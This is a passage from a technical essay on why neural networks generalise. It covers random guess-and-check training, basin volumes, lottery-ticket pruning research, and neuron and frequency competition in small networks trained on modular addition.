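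The amount of data cannot fully explain the disagreement either. Pakman and colleagues place Yang's experiments in the high-data regime, but Yang's MNIST task had 250 training images and the spiral task had 40 points. With 300 images, Pakman's random interpolators were still well behind gradient descent. Yang's networks were also much smaller, had continuous weights and had to reach a low loss, which is stricter than making no errors. This stricter requirement may matter a good deal, since Chiang and colleagues found that among guessed networks that all fitted the training images, those with lower normalised loss generalised better.

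### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can either fail or succeed completely, depending on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorisation, where the learner fills in a low-rank matrix from too few measurements. They defined the generalisation loss as the average squared error on measurements orthogonal to the training ones, whose values the training data alone do not constrain.

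The width theorem covers activations that are antisymmetric, such as tanh or no activation at all. The weights are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, scaled so that signals keep their size as the network widens. Guess and check accepts any draw with a training loss below a fixed threshold $\epsilon_t$. For Gaussian weights and width $k$,

$$P(L_{\text{gen}} < \epsilon_g \mid L_{\text{train}} < \epsilon_t) - P(L_{\text{gen}} < \epsilon_g) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

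The right-hand side means that the difference is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$. So in a very wide network, checking random draws against the training data is no better than taking the first draw.

With two layers and no activation, each entry of the learned matrix is a sum of $k$ random products, one for each hidden neuron, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $k$ grows, by the central limit theorem. Different entries are uncorrelated, so in the limit they are independent, and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. In the small table with 1, 2 and 2 filled in and the last corner blank, gradient descent from a tiny start fills in about 4. If the entries of a very wide random factorisation have variance 1, guess and check fills in a number within 0.5 of 4 about once in every 4,400 guesses that fit the known entries, the same rate as guessing without checking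 those entries.

An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix when the network has two layers and no activation function, and the measurements are suitable. Together, the two results give a case where guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

The depth theorem needs stronger assumptions. There is no activation, the true matrix has rank 1 and size 1, and the weights are Gaussian but rescaled so that their product also has size 1. The measurements must roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank 2 or less. Then, for some constant $c$ and depth $d$,

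$$P(L_{\text{gen}} \ge c\,\epsilon_t \mid L_{\text{train}} < \epsilon_t) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Each random layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply across layers. If every layer stretched the strongest direction 1.5 times as much as the next, the ratio would be about 58 after 10 layers and 190,000 after 30. The product of many random layers is therefore almost always close to rank 1. The difference between two rank-1 matrices has rank at most 2, so the measurements are enough to distinguish them. A nearly rank-1 matrix that fits the measurements must therefore be close to the true one.

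In experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements, the performance of guess and check fell to chance as width grew and approached that of gradient descent as depth grew. This happened even with a leaky ReLU activation, which neither theorem covers.

The theorems are compatible with the result that random networks generalise if a small enough teacher network exists, because the number of examples needed for that guarantee can grow with the width, whereas the theorems hold it fixed. They also don't imply that guessing does no better than chance for wide image networks. The proof treats each column of the matrix as the network's output on an input with a single 1 in it. Two such inputs don't overlap, but photographs do, so even a very wide random network tends to give similar photographs similar outputs. That is presumably why Peleg and Hein's guessed networks stayed well above 50% at every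 width. Alexander and colleagues also note that the width theorem fixes the training threshold in advance. For a given width, a much stricter threshold might still give good generalisation.

### How large the basins are

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a trained language model with about 31 million weights:

$$\Pr(\text{Pythia 31M}) \approx 10^{-360{,}000{,}000}$$

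Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights, pick random directions, and search along each one for the distance $r$ at which the model's predictions have changed by more than a small amount. With $n$ weights, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of $r^n$. With a million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another adds $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much to the average, so a random sample nearly always misses the directions that contribute most, and the estimate comes out far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

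The estimate corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a common format uses to store each one. Either the true volume is considerably larger, or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initial distribution. Even an exact figure would not count against the volume hypothesis, because it would give the chance of drawing this particular model's behaviour, not the chance of drawing any good language model. The hypothesis concerns the ratio of good volume to bad.

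Comparisons between networks give more direct evidence about that ratio. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights normally, and trained a "poisoned" copy to fit the training images but do badly on others. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images. They then measured the size of each network's basin, meaning how far its weights could move from their final values before its loss on a given training set passed a threshold. When the loss was measured on 60 images, networks trained on those 60 had much larger basins than networks trained on the full set. But a plain network trained on 60 images labelled only 67.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.7% for one trained on all 60,000.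 The better solution was also available when training on 60 images, but its basin was too small for training to find.

More data changes which basins are largest. Almost every basin shrinks as the training set grows, but the poor ones shrink faster and eventually no longer fit. In image tasks, the greatest distance that Fan and colleagues could move followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

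$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}$$

For the plain network on MNIST, $\alpha$ was about −0.18, so ten times as much data cut the distance by a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would shrink the volume by a factor of more than $10^{18{,}000}$.

The pattern failed on a spiral dataset and on modular arithmetic, where training on larger samples sometimes found smaller basins than other basins that also fit the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may add up to a large total volume. That is possible, but their method measures one basin at a time, so it cannot test this. Without this total, basin measurements can support the volume hypothesis more easily than they can refute it.

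### What substitution can settle

In these experiments, random sampling reproduces a substantial share of gradient descent's above-chance accuracy, and the share grows with the amount of training data. In Pakman's base model on MNIST, where chance is 10%, random interpolators reached 38% of that accuracy with 30 images and 83% with 600. The architecture, the weight distribution and the training labels are enough to produce this share without following a gradient.

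Gradient descent was responsible for the rest, at least in the networks of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues. If replacing it with random guessing lowers accuracy, as it did in those networks, gradient descent must contribute something that filtering random guesses does not. Equal accuracy would be harder to interpret, as the two-weight model shows.

To separate filtering from adjustment, Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already accepted. These networks made no training errors, so a filter would have left them unchanged. SGD kept changing them, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. The final networks were about as good as those SGD produced from ordinary random weights.

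## Lottery tickets: subnetworks present before training

Guess and check tests a random network as a whole, but every random network contains an enormous number of smaller ones, each formed by deleting some of its connections. Deleting a connection means setting its weight to zero, and a mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which weights to keep. If one of the smaller networks already suits the task, training might work by finding it.

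Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared such a subnetwork to a winning lottery ticket. People now use the name for three different claims:

- The lottery ticket hypothesis: a random network contains a winning ticket, a sparse subnetwork that, trained alone from its original initial weights, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps.
- The lottery ticket conjecture: when SGD trains the full network, it finds a winning ticket and trains that.
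- The strong lottery ticket hypothesis: a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with no training of its weights at all.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. For example, a ticket could train well alone even if SGD made no special use of it in the full network.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin found their tickets with a procedure that alternates between training and deleting:

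1. Draw random initial weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, delete a fixed share of the remaining weights (often 20%), starting with those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Go back to step 2, holding the deleted weights at zero, until the network is as sparse as desired.

With 20% deleted each time, seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, since $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$.

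In a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of the weights left, test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% were left. On CIFAR-10, tickets in three small convolutional networks were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

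Frankle and Carbin compared the tickets with two controls. The first, sparse networks with randomly chosen connections, learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The second kept the ticket's connections but drew new initial weights. On MNIST, at 21% of the weights, the original ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.5 times as fast as the version with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. The initial weights therefore matter by the intervention test. The connections matter too, because moderately pruned tickets in two of the convolutional networks matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy even with new initial weights.

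The hypothesis fails in its original form for larger networks. In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found tickets at high learning rates only if they raised the rate gradually at the start. Later researchers changed step 4, resetting the surviving weights to the values they had a little way into training instead of their initial values. This is known as rewinding. For example, *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) rewinds ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, to step 3,000. By then the network has gone through the CIFAR-10 training images seven and a half times.

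Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* that very sparse tickets in the same architecture did badly when trained from the initial weights and improved with later rewind points, up to a plateau. Rewinding probably helps because the early steps commit the run to one region of the loss surface. Whatever the reason, a ticket that works only after rewinding was not fully present at initialisation, and some of what makes it trainable came from the data.

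### What a ticket preserves

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which properties of the initial weights matter. They pruned small networks like those of Frankle and Carbin, but replaced the surviving initial weights before retraining. The networks trained worse than the original ticket with new random values, with the old values reshuffled, and with a constant given a plus or minus sign. All three replacements worked better when each weight kept its original sign, and the reshuffled and constant values then worked about as well as the original ones.

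So in these networks, the ticket seems to need only one bit from each initial weight, its sign. A random weight has the right sign half the time, so this luck is fairly ordinary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the optimiser easily changes a weight's size but does not easily move it through zero to the opposite sign.

The values given to deleted weights also matter. Freezing them at their initial values instead of zero gave worse networks, except at high levels of pruning. Zhou and colleagues suspected that zero works well because magnitude pruning tends to delete weights that were already shrinking during training, so deletion moves them further in the same direction. To test this, they set a deleted weight to zero only if it had shrunk, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. The resulting networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low levels of pruning and better at high ones. Masking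 is therefore partly a crude form of training, because it moves weights in the direction that gradient descent had already moved them.

A mask also depends on which neuron does what. Suppose a task needs one strong neuron and the network has two. In network A, the first neuron grows during training, so pruning deletes the second. In network B, which starts from different random weights, the second neuron would grow instead, so applying A's mask to B deletes the neuron that B needs. Swapping the two neurons' entries in the mask makes it keep the right one.

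Adnan and colleagues did this with real networks. They trained A and B fully and paired their neurons to make each pair's activity on the training images as similar as possible. Then they rearranged A's mask to match the pairing and trained B with it, starting from an early checkpoint. The rearranged mask did better than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on the CIFAR tasks the gap grew with sparsity. A mask can therefore be useful with more than one draw of the initial weights. But they had to train A fully to get the mask, so their method does not find tickets without training either.

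In ordinary networks it is hard to tell what the surviving weights compute. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, therefore used tiny networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, on a task with a known solution. The inputs are on or off, and the network should output yes whenever all four inputs in any one of several groups are on. Training produces neurons with positive weights on all four inputs of a group, which provide evidence for yes, and neurons with one positive and three negative weights, which provide evidence for no. These are the weights on the original inputs, after correcting for an extra layer that mixes them. Knowing these patterns, Bebchuk and Shavit could count how many of the four weights were wrong at initialisation, for every neuron and every group.

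They found that winning tickets correspond to places that started close to a finished pattern. Such places are common when the initial signs are random. Four given weights are all positive with probability 1/16, and at most one is negative with probability 5/16. With 16 neurons and 8 groups there are 128 places, so about 40 start within one sign of the all-positive pattern. Training completed the pattern in some of these places but not in others, especially on neurons where several patterns competed for space.

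However, the mask created new patterns as well as preserving good starting points. In the run that Bebchuk and Shavit describe in most detail, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8%. Keeping only the largest 25% of the weights into its hidden neurons cut this to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the initial weights gave 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after. Each entry in a pattern is a sum over many weights, so deleting some weights changes the patterns. In this run, it created many that the full random network did not have. Retraining also put some patterns on different neurons from those the full network had used.

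Bebchuk and Shavit explain the tickets of small networks that compute Boolean formulas. They compare this result to curing cancer in mice, and nobody knows yet how far it extends.

### Does gradient descent train the ticket?

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not tested this. The conjecture would explain why large networks are easier to train than sparse ones, since a large network contains more subnetworks and is therefore more likely to contain a good one. The selection account also depends on the conjecture, because the existence of a ticket does not explain what the full network learns if the ticket plays no part in the full network's training.

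Pruning experiments can't easily test the conjecture because the mask comes from the trained network. Adnan and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Evci and colleagues that a ticket in effect relearns the pruned solution it came from. They also found that the ticket and the full network end up in the same low-loss region, after correcting for a distortion caused by averaging two networks' weights. One would expect this whether SGD had been training the ticket all along or had built the solution with all the weights and pruning then located it.

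Bebchuk and Shavit's toy run is evidence against a strict version of the conjecture. If SGD had trained only the ticket, deleting everything else should have done little harm, but it lowered the trained network's accuracy by 25 points.

One could test the conjecture more directly by deleting a ticket from the full network before training. If the network then learned less well, the ticket had mattered, but if it learned just as well, it might have used another ticket. Because the conjecture is compatible with both results, it predicts very little unless someone can specify beforehand which subnetworks count as tickets.

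### Subnetworks that work without training

Zhou and colleagues also tested masked networks without training the remaining weights. An untrained network labels about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance. When they kept only the weights that were large after a separate training run from the same initialization, and reset them to their initial values, the network labelled nearly 40% correctly. Keeping only the large weights whose sign had not changed raised accuracy to 80% on MNIST and gave 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign gave up to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. The mask was the only thing taken from the trained network, so it must have contained information about the task.

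They then trained the mask, giving each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. With signed constants and some rescaling, the best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Training the weights of the same networks normally gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They started with a Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, and never changed any of them. Their best mask kept 20.6 million weights, and the resulting subnetwork labelled 73.3% of the test images correctly. A normally trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, is equally accurate. A normally trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. Each weight in the best subnetwork was a fixed constant with only its sign chosen at random. With Gaussian weights, accuracy was 68.0%.

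Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every connection a score and uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, 30% of them in this case. After each batch of images it updates the score of the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$:

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, Z_u\, w_{uv}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the fixed random weight, $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to neuron $v$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Ordinary training would change the weight in proportion to $\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} Z_u$. The score update is the same expression multiplied by the weight's fixed value. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore still used gradient descent, but applied it to the scores instead of the weights, for 100 passes over the training images.

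Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, also use gradients, attaching a gate to each frozen weight and training the gates. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy with under 10% of its random weights, whereas edge-popup needed half of them for the same accuracy. An untrained Swin-T, an image transformer, reached 80%, compared with 87.3% for a fully trained one.

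### Making any weight out of random ones

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason why such subnetworks exist. It proves that for any target network with ReLU activations and bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within $\epsilon$ of the target's on every input of length 1 or less. The required width is polynomial in the size of the target and in $1/\epsilon$.

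The proof constructs the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.7. In the random network, that input can reach the next neuron along many two-step paths, each of which multiplies it by the product of two random weights. If there are enough paths, one of these products will be close to 0.7, and the mask deletes the other paths. Because of the ReLU activations, negative inputs need a second path. Each layer of the target takes two layers of the random network, so the random network is twice as deep as the target.

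Waiting for a single match is inefficient, though. If the candidates are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, each has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of 0.7, so a match takes about 100 candidates on average. Getting within three millionths takes more than 300,000.

In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020), Pensia and colleagues keep several candidates for each weight and let their contributions add up. Take 20 random numbers between −1 and 1. Each can be in or out, so they have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, each with its own sum. Most of these sums lie within a few units of zero, where there are usually more than 100,000 of them per unit of length. One of them will therefore typically be within a few millionths of 0.7, or of any other moderate target. Each additional random number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the error. A linear function with $d$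 weights, in a network with $l$ layers, thus needs only on the order of

$$d \log \frac{d\,l}{\epsilon}$$

random weights, and the random network has to be only a logarithmic factor wider than the target.

The 20 choices that define a subset amount to 20 bits. Writing down a number between −1 and 1 to within three millionths takes about 18 bits, so choosing the subset takes at least as much information as writing down the weight. John Wentworth's example of parallel connections with strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is the same construction with powers of two in place of random numbers, and its mask is the weight written in binary.

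The theorems apply to bad targets as well as good ones. A random network wide enough to contain a good dog recogniser very probably also contains a subnetwork that gives the opposite answer on every photograph. So the existence of a strong ticket cannot explain why training ends at the good subnetwork.

Finding the best mask can also be very hard. Malach and colleagues show that if an efficient method could always find it, that method would solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. This result applies to the worst case, and the success of edge-popup suggests that finding a mask is easier for photographs.

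Strong tickets lose much of their power if the mask can delete only whole neurons. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues proved that choosing among random neurons is about as powerful as freezing the hidden layer and training only the output weights. Such a model cannot approximate even a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with the input dimension. Masks over individual weights do better because they can change which incoming weights each neuron keeps, but the resulting neurons did not exist as units before someone chose the mask.

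### The information in a mask

The ImageNet mask keeps 30% of 69 million weights. There are about $2^{61{,}000{,}000}$ ways to choose them, so the mask can hold up to 61 million bits. The labels for ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, which fall into 1,000 classes, come to roughly 13 million bits. The mask's capacity therefore doesn't limit how much label information training can put into it, though the actual mask may contain far less information about the data than it has room for.

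Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that one should count this information as part of the size of the network. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their effective parameter count is

$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx I(m; D) + \|m\|_1$$

where $\|m\|_1$ is the number of weights that the mask $m$ keeps and $I(m; D)$ is the mutual information between the mask and the training data $D$. The mutual information is zero if one chooses the mask without looking at the data. If a network has a million weights and one keeps 5% of them, the mask can contain up to 286,000 bits, so a mask that depends heavily on the data could add far more to $p_{\text{eff}}$ than the 50,000 remaining weights do.

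Kumar and colleagues prove that this count limits how smoothly a network can fit noisy data. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input dimensions, and the network's training error is lower than the noise in the labels by $\epsilon$. Then the steepest slope of the network's function is at least of order

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing $p_{\text{eff}}$ by 100 makes this minimum slope ten times as large, and a tiny change to the input can change a steep function's answer. A sparse network with a data-independent mask is therefore subject to a restriction that may not apply to an equally sparse winning ticket. The theorem gives only a necessary condition, so a mask that contains a lot of information about the data can still be a bad one.

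The argument assumes that iterative pruning produces masks with high mutual information, which Kumar and colleagues could measure directly only in a tiny network. In larger networks, they measured how many noisy training examples a pruned network could memorise. At equal sparsity, networks from iterative pruning memorised more than networks pruned at initialisation, as the theory predicts. The theorem does not cover large language models, which do not fit the noise in their pretraining data.

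Searching through all possible masks instead of using gradient descent would raise the same issue. Kumar and colleagues point out that testing every subnetwork on the data and keeping the best also produces a mask that has high mutual information with the data. Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) ran a practical version of this search in *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*. They started with 100 random masks, flipped random bits, combined pairs of masks and kept those that did best on the training data, choosing the sparser mask in a tie. On small classification tasks, this sometimes found sparser and more accurate subnetworks than the best previous method, although selecting by accuracy worked less well as the number of classes grew.

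This search is selection in the full sense, because it varies masks blindly and uses no gradient. But the selection is cumulative, like the selection that produces antibodies late in an immune response, so the final mask need not have been among the first 100 masks. Even when a search is plainly selective, much of the result can come from the training data.

The distinction between choosing weights and setting them is also a matter of degree. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection has $K$ fixed random values, and training chooses one of them. On MNIST, a network with Frankle and Carbin's design reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network with eight values per connection outperformed the same network trained normally. Choosing among eight values supplies up to three bits of information per connection. With thousands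 of values per connection, the procedure would be hard to distinguish from ordinary training with rounded weights.

### Finding tickets cheaply

If tickets were available before training in a practical sense, it should be possible to find them without first training the full network, and researchers have tried many ways to do so. SNIP scores each initial weight by how much deleting it would change the loss, while SynFlow does not use the data. Kumar and colleagues summarise a 2020 comparison by Frankle and others, in which such methods barely beat random pruning and the ones that used data did no better than SynFlow. Shuffling the mask within each layer also did not hurt the result, so the methods had apparently found how many connections to keep in each layer, but not which ones.

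Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that lottery tickets exist but conclude that they have not become practical, because nobody had found a viable way to identify them before training and it was unclear whether current hardware could turn their sparsity into faster training. They quote Jonathan Frankle, who said in 2023 that people should no longer research lottery tickets, though his original paper still had lessons for how to do science.

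Arora and Teuscher have since made the search much cheaper. They argue that the older methods fail because they score each weight separately, although the effect of deleting one weight depends on which others remain. Their method, Concrete Ticket Search (CTS), freezes the weights and gives each one an adjustable probability of being kept. It then uses gradients to adjust all the probabilities together, so that the sparse network's outputs stay close to those of the full one. These are results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights left:

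| Method | Total passes over the data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| CTS, quick version | 180 | 79.0% |
| CTS | 320 | 80.3% |
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |

The quick version comes within two percentage points of iterative pruning's accuracy in about a seventeenth of the time. With only 0.7% of the weights left, CTS reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while iterative pruning reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. Arora and Teuscher note that CTS's advantage in accuracy over iterative pruning appears mainly at such extreme sparsity. Its tickets also pass the checks that the older methods fail. CTS uses the training images to choose its mask and starts from the weights at step 3,000, so it finds tickets in a network that has already begun to learn.

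## Competition between neurons and features during training

Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that SGD finds and trains a winning ticket is easier to study in small networks, where researchers can follow each neuron from its random initialization to its final role. Some neurons and features outcompete others because of where they started, but training also changes them greatly.

### Neurons that start near a useful direction

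A neuron's incoming weights form a vector. Its direction determines which inputs activate the neuron, and its length determines how strongly they do. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) studies how direction and length change as networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons learn to separate two classes, starting from small weights.

A ReLU neuron outputs zero on some training images, and those images contribute nothing to its gradient. Early in training, when every prediction is still near 50%, the other images pull the neuron towards a target direction, which is the sum of those from one class minus the sum of those from the other. Neurons that start with similar directions are active on similar sets of images, so they have similar targets and turn towards each other.

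A neuron's growth depends on how close it is to its target. Let $\delta$ be the angle between them, and let $a$ be the length of the neuron's incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights. Before the loss drops,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lambda\, G \cos(\delta)\, a$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the length of the target vector. A neuron perpendicular to its target turns but hardly grows, while one that is nearly aligned grows exponentially. Suppose two neurons start equally large, at 26 and 53 degrees from the same target, so that their cosines are 0.9 and 0.6. If the angles stayed fixed, the second would have grown 100-fold by the time the first had grown 1,000-fold.

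The large neurons then reduce the network's error. Since $G$ depends on that error, growth slows for the whole group, and the neurons that were late to align stay small. Each neuron grows in proportion to its size, as in the squared-weight model, but here the growth rate depends on the neuron's direction.

Pinson tested the account with 250 neurons and 200 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With very small starting weights, the angle at initialisation largely predicted a neuron's final size, and the angle at step 500, just before the loss dropped, predicted it very well. Pinson judged this from plots and gave no correlation coefficient. Many neurons also became near-duplicates. Merging those that pointed in almost the same direction cut the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

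The effect weakened when the starting weights had a more conventional size, and further with 2,000 images, though the early angles still had some predictive value. Pinson gives two reasons why prediction can't be perfect. Some groups of neurons learn later than others, so a neuron that seems to have lost may not have started growing yet. The targets also move once the loss drops.

A winning neuron's alignment with its target probably comes mostly from the updates. With 1,024 inputs, the best of 250 random directions would typically still be about 85 degrees from a fixed target, though the actual angles could be smaller because the real targets differ between neurons. Picking the best of 250 neurons supplies at most 8 bits of information, while the target is a direction in 1,024 dimensions that depends on the training images. A new seed changes which neurons win, but I'd expect the main target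 directions to be similar if the images are the same.

### Modular addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. With 23 numbers, from 0 to 22, the sum of 15 and 12 is 27, which wraps around to 4. The network gets each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

One way to solve the task is to place the numbers on a circle. If there are $p$ numbers, put $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence goes around the circle. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and the network can score each possible answer $c$ by

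$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

This equals 1 at the correct answer and is lower everywhere else. But with $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the answers next to the correct one still score 0.998, so a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the highest-scoring wrong ones.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, and the answers one above and one below it score about −2. Removing these frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

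He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed how such a solution develops in a simpler network, with $p = 23$ and one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has one incoming weight for every number and one outgoing weight for every answer. Any such list of 23 weights is the sum of a constant and waves of up to 11 different frequencies. Every neuron starts with all 11 frequencies and ends with essentially one, though all 11 still appear somewhere in the network.

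To see what makes a neuron useful, suppose its incoming weight for number $j$ is $\cos(\omega j + \phi)$, with $\omega = 2\pi k/p$, and its activation function squares its input. Given the numbers $x$ and $y$, its output is

$$\left[\cos(\omega x + \phi) + \cos(\omega y + \phi)\right]^2 = 2\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\left[1 + \cos(\omega(x+y) + 2\phi)\right]$$

Squaring produces a wave that depends on the sum $x + y$, shifted by $2\phi$. Outgoing weights of $\cos(\omega j + \psi)$ turn this wave into support for the correct answer only when $\psi = 2\phi$. The misalignment $D = 2\phi - \psi$ measures how far the two layers are from this condition.

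### A race between frequencies

Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the sizes of one frequency in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. While all weights are small, and for the squaring activation, He and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

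(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the separate phases imply a plus.) The misalignment shrinks towards zero, faster when the sizes are large, and the sizes grow faster when the misalignment is small. The sizes also grow faster than exponentially, because each growth rate depends on a product of two sizes.

Take three frequencies in one neuron that start at the same size but with different misalignments. Solving the equations gives these values of $\beta$, as multiples of its starting value:

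| Initial misalignment | When the leader has doubled | When the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.0 | 100 |
| 60° | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| 120° | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The 120° frequency shrinks at first because $\cos D$ is negative, and recovers once its phases have turned far enough. By the last column, even this frequency is within about 5 degrees of alignment, but the leading frequency is about 50 times as large.

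A frequency's initial size also affects whether it wins. If the 60° frequency had started just 8% larger in both layers, it would have beaten the 20° one. He et al. prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. Their simulations show that starting larger is also an advantage.

"Competition" is a slightly misleading word for this early stage, because no frequency appears in another's equation. The frequencies grow independently at different rates, and can affect one another only once the network's outputs are large enough to change the error.

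The random initialization thus selects a neuron's frequency, and the choice reflects almost nothing about the task. Multiplying every number by 2 turns one correct addition into another, since $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$, and it also turns one frequency into another. The same holds for any nonzero multiplier when $p$ is prime, so with all pairs in the training set, no frequency is better than the rest. A different seed gives a neuron a different frequency and phase, but the updates produce the single-frequency pattern and the relation $\psi = 2\phi$ from almost any initialization.

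The candidates also depend on the data. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the statistics of the training examples instead of assuming them. If the first number is fixed at $x$, the correct answer is the second number shifted by $x$. All such shifts share one set of basic patterns, the waves, so the gradient acts on each wave almost separately. Training mainly changes the sizes of fixed patterns, as in matrix factorisation with commuting measurements.

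No single neuron can add reliably. Each one also produces stray waves that raise the scores of wrong answers, but these largely cancel when many neurons have the same frequency and different phases. He et al. show that a fully varied set of neurons gives the correct answer the highest score, with false peaks half as high at $2x$ and $2y$. When they built networks of 128 such neurons by hand, confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss from about $10^{-14}$ to 4.8. The variety comes from the random initialization. If the initial phases are evenly spread, they remain so after alignment. The combined algorithm therefore needs both varied initial phases and the updates that align each neuron.

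### Which frequencies survive in the whole network

In the network of He and colleagues, every frequency dominates in some neurons. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied a network where most frequencies disappear during training. The network represents each of 59 numbers by an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable weights, which it passes to two hidden layers. The initial random embeddings contain all 29 possible frequencies at similar strengths, but usually only three to five remain after training.

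Across 10 initial embeddings with 50 runs each, a frequency's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. A simple classifier using both initial strength and early growth rate separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. If four of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting "dead" would be right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the two groups were balanced.

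The interventions are more convincing. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger in the initial embedding, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This result passes the intervention test and identifies the frequency as the candidate for selection.

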